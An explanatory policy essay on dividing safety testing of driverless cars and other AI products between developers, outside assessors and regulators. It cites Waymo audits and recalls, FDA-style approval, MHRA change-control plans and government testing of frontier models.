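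Public trust is a weaker argument for independent testing, because people can trust a certificate too much. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules but warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology". An outside certificate deserves trust only if it describes what the assessor examined.

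### What can only the developer do?

Nobody outside Waymo could run most of its tests, because they depend on its simulator, its recorded drives and engineers who know why the software behaves as it does. Governments may also lack the staff. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group discussing wider use of virtual tests hasn't yet settled how to ensure that authorities and their technical services are qualified to assess them.

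Outside testing can also delay fixes. Waymo installed its school bus update in 12 days, and waiting a month for an outside laboratory would have left the cars making the same error for longer. The developer should also remain responsible for finding faults, because an assessor sees the product only briefly. In January 2024, a 737 MAX lost a panel in flight because Boeing had left out four bolts. The FAA itself had issued the certificate for that individual plane, and no final inspection had caught the missing bolts.

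An assessor can catch false results by rerunning a small random sample of the developer's tests. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 simulated scenarios and wrongly reports 100 failures as passes. If the assessor reruns 300 scenarios chosen at random, or 3% of the total, the chance of finding at least one false result is about 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. The developer must hand over all its results before it learns which ones the assessor will check.

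The sample would not reveal a scenario that the developer never included, such as a police car blocking a lane without cones. The assessor should therefore also write some scenarios of its own and keep them secret until the test.

### What have outside audits of driverless cars covered?

Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. For the safety case, the auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and checked that the company followed its own procedures. They compared these with an international standard and with guidance from an industry consortium. For remote assistance, they also spent several days watching staff at work.

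In its account of the audit, Waymo mentions no test of the cars' driving and no judgment about whether its pass marks were strict enough. The audit is evidence that Waymo has an orderly way of building its argument for safety, but a company can follow a good procedure and still release a bad update. The audit took several months, so it probably overlapped with the release that caused the school bus errors. Waymo announced the result in the same month that it finished installing the fix.

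An earlier review by TÜV SÜD did include the cars. Waymo (2024) described it as the first independent review of a driverless company's work with the emergency services. The auditors took part in closed-course tests and confirmed that the cars could recognise instructions from officers, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). Two years later, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars because they did not always stay stopped when an officer directed traffic by hand. The 2024 finding may have been correct for the software and situations tested. A certificate should therefore name the software version it covers and expire when the behaviour it certifies changes, and an assessor should repeat the relevant tests before renewing it.

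### Can driverless cars copy drug approval?

Drug companies run most of their own trials, but regulators control how they use the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Safe before sale* (2023), drawing on interviews with 20 experts. The FDA asks for more evidence when a product is riskier or more novel. Developers of the riskiest products agree a test protocol with the agency and must prove safety at several "approval gates". The agency can also inspect their data and systems.

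The institute was asking how to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots, but the agreed protocol would suit robotaxis too. Before Waymo tested its June 2026 remedy for closed freeway lanes, the regulator and the company could have agreed on the number and layouts of the closures and the pass mark. Waymo then couldn't have chosen an easier test after seeing the results.

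The Ada Lovelace Institute also identifies drawbacks to FDA-style approval. It is expensive, which favours large companies. The FDA assesses a product for a narrow use, while a general-purpose model can be used for almost anything. Regulators may come to depend on the industry for expertise. The FDA's approach suits a robotaxi, which has one task and a defined operating domain, better than a chatbot or a conversational robot, which people can ask about anything.

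Frequent updates are the biggest problem for the analogy with drug approval. A pill sold in its tenth year contains the same drug as in its first, so the original trial is still relevant. If a driverless car's developer updates the software every month and approval takes six months, six newer versions will be waiting by the time the first is approved, and some of them may fix dangerous defects. But the developer can rerun its simulations on every new version, while a drug company can't quickly repeat a two-year trial. Software therefore needs faster approval than a drug, though it can also be tested more often.

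Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has been working on the same problem for medical AI. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a year of trials with seven products, chosen from 51 applications. Many existing rules are designed for devices that stay the same and behave predictably. One remedy the MHRA explored is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer specifies in advance what it may change, how it will test each change and what result it must achieve. Once the regulator has approved the plan, updates within its limits don't need new approval. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider described in its first assessment.

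A robotaxi company could use such a plan to cover improvements in how its cars recognise cones, and run a fixed test of closed lanes on every release. A change to the priority the cars give a closure over other hazards would fall outside the plan and need a new review. But a small change to one function can affect another, as happened with Waymo's school bus errors. The plan should therefore require tests of all the most dangerous situations after every update, however minor the developer considers it.

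The MHRA also found that a statistically significant change isn't always clinically important. A developer that simulates ten million trips could detect that a new release brakes a hundredth of a second later, which may not matter, but if it tests only 50 encounters with stopped school buses, it could easily miss a dangerous increase in illegal passes. The regulator should decide how large a change is dangerous, then require enough tests to detect a change of that size.

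Language models can also go beyond their intended purpose. One product in the MHRA's trials turned doctors' conversations into notes, and the regulator examined when such a tool begins to influence clinical decisions. A companion robot that moves from small talk to advice about doses raises the same question. If its maker never intended a medical use, the robot may fall outside the MHRA's remit, so another authority would have to check the advice.

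Governments have also tested frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, before release. In late 2024, British and American government institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements that left release decisions to the companies. In 2025, the American institute received early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found two security flaws that could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that outsiders with enough access can find dangerous faults a capable developer missed, and that their tests needn't delay a release for long. But a company can decline a voluntary test or give the testers too little time.

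### Who should do what?

The evidence supports leaving most of the work with the developer but taking several decisions away from it.

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Run the full set of tests on every release | Developer | It has the simulator, the recorded data and the engineers |
| Rerun a random sample and add secret scenarios | Outside assessor | This can expose false results and software tuned to known tests |
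| Choose the assessor | Regulator | An assessor who depends on the developer for work may be lenient |
| Set pass marks for the most dangerous situations | Regulator | The developer gains from low ones |
| Approve the first release and major changes | Regulator | The public bears much of the risk |
| Release an urgent repair | Developer, with a check by the assessor within days | Waiting could expose more people to the defect |

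For a home robot, the outside assessor should concentrate on the risks of fire, excessive force and dangerous conversations. A small company could use a shared laboratory and should face lighter rules for routine features, since expensive approval might keep a safer product off the market.

Companies should pay for the assessors through a common fund. A yearly fee of $500 for each of Waymo's 4,488 cars would raise about $2.2 million, nearly 700 times California's application fee, and would add less than $1.50 a day to the cost of running each car.

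Morrison would probably object to giving the regulator so much discretion, because he wants manufacturers to know in advance whether a car complies. Fixed pass marks would partly satisfy him, but secret scenarios would not. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants more oversight than this for foundation models, with third-party audits before release, regulators who examine the most important safety evidence themselves, and a second approval for high-risk uses. That much oversight would be reasonable for a new robotaxi service. For a monthly update, a full approval would take too long, and the regulator's limited staff would do more good checking the few behaviours most likely to kill someone.
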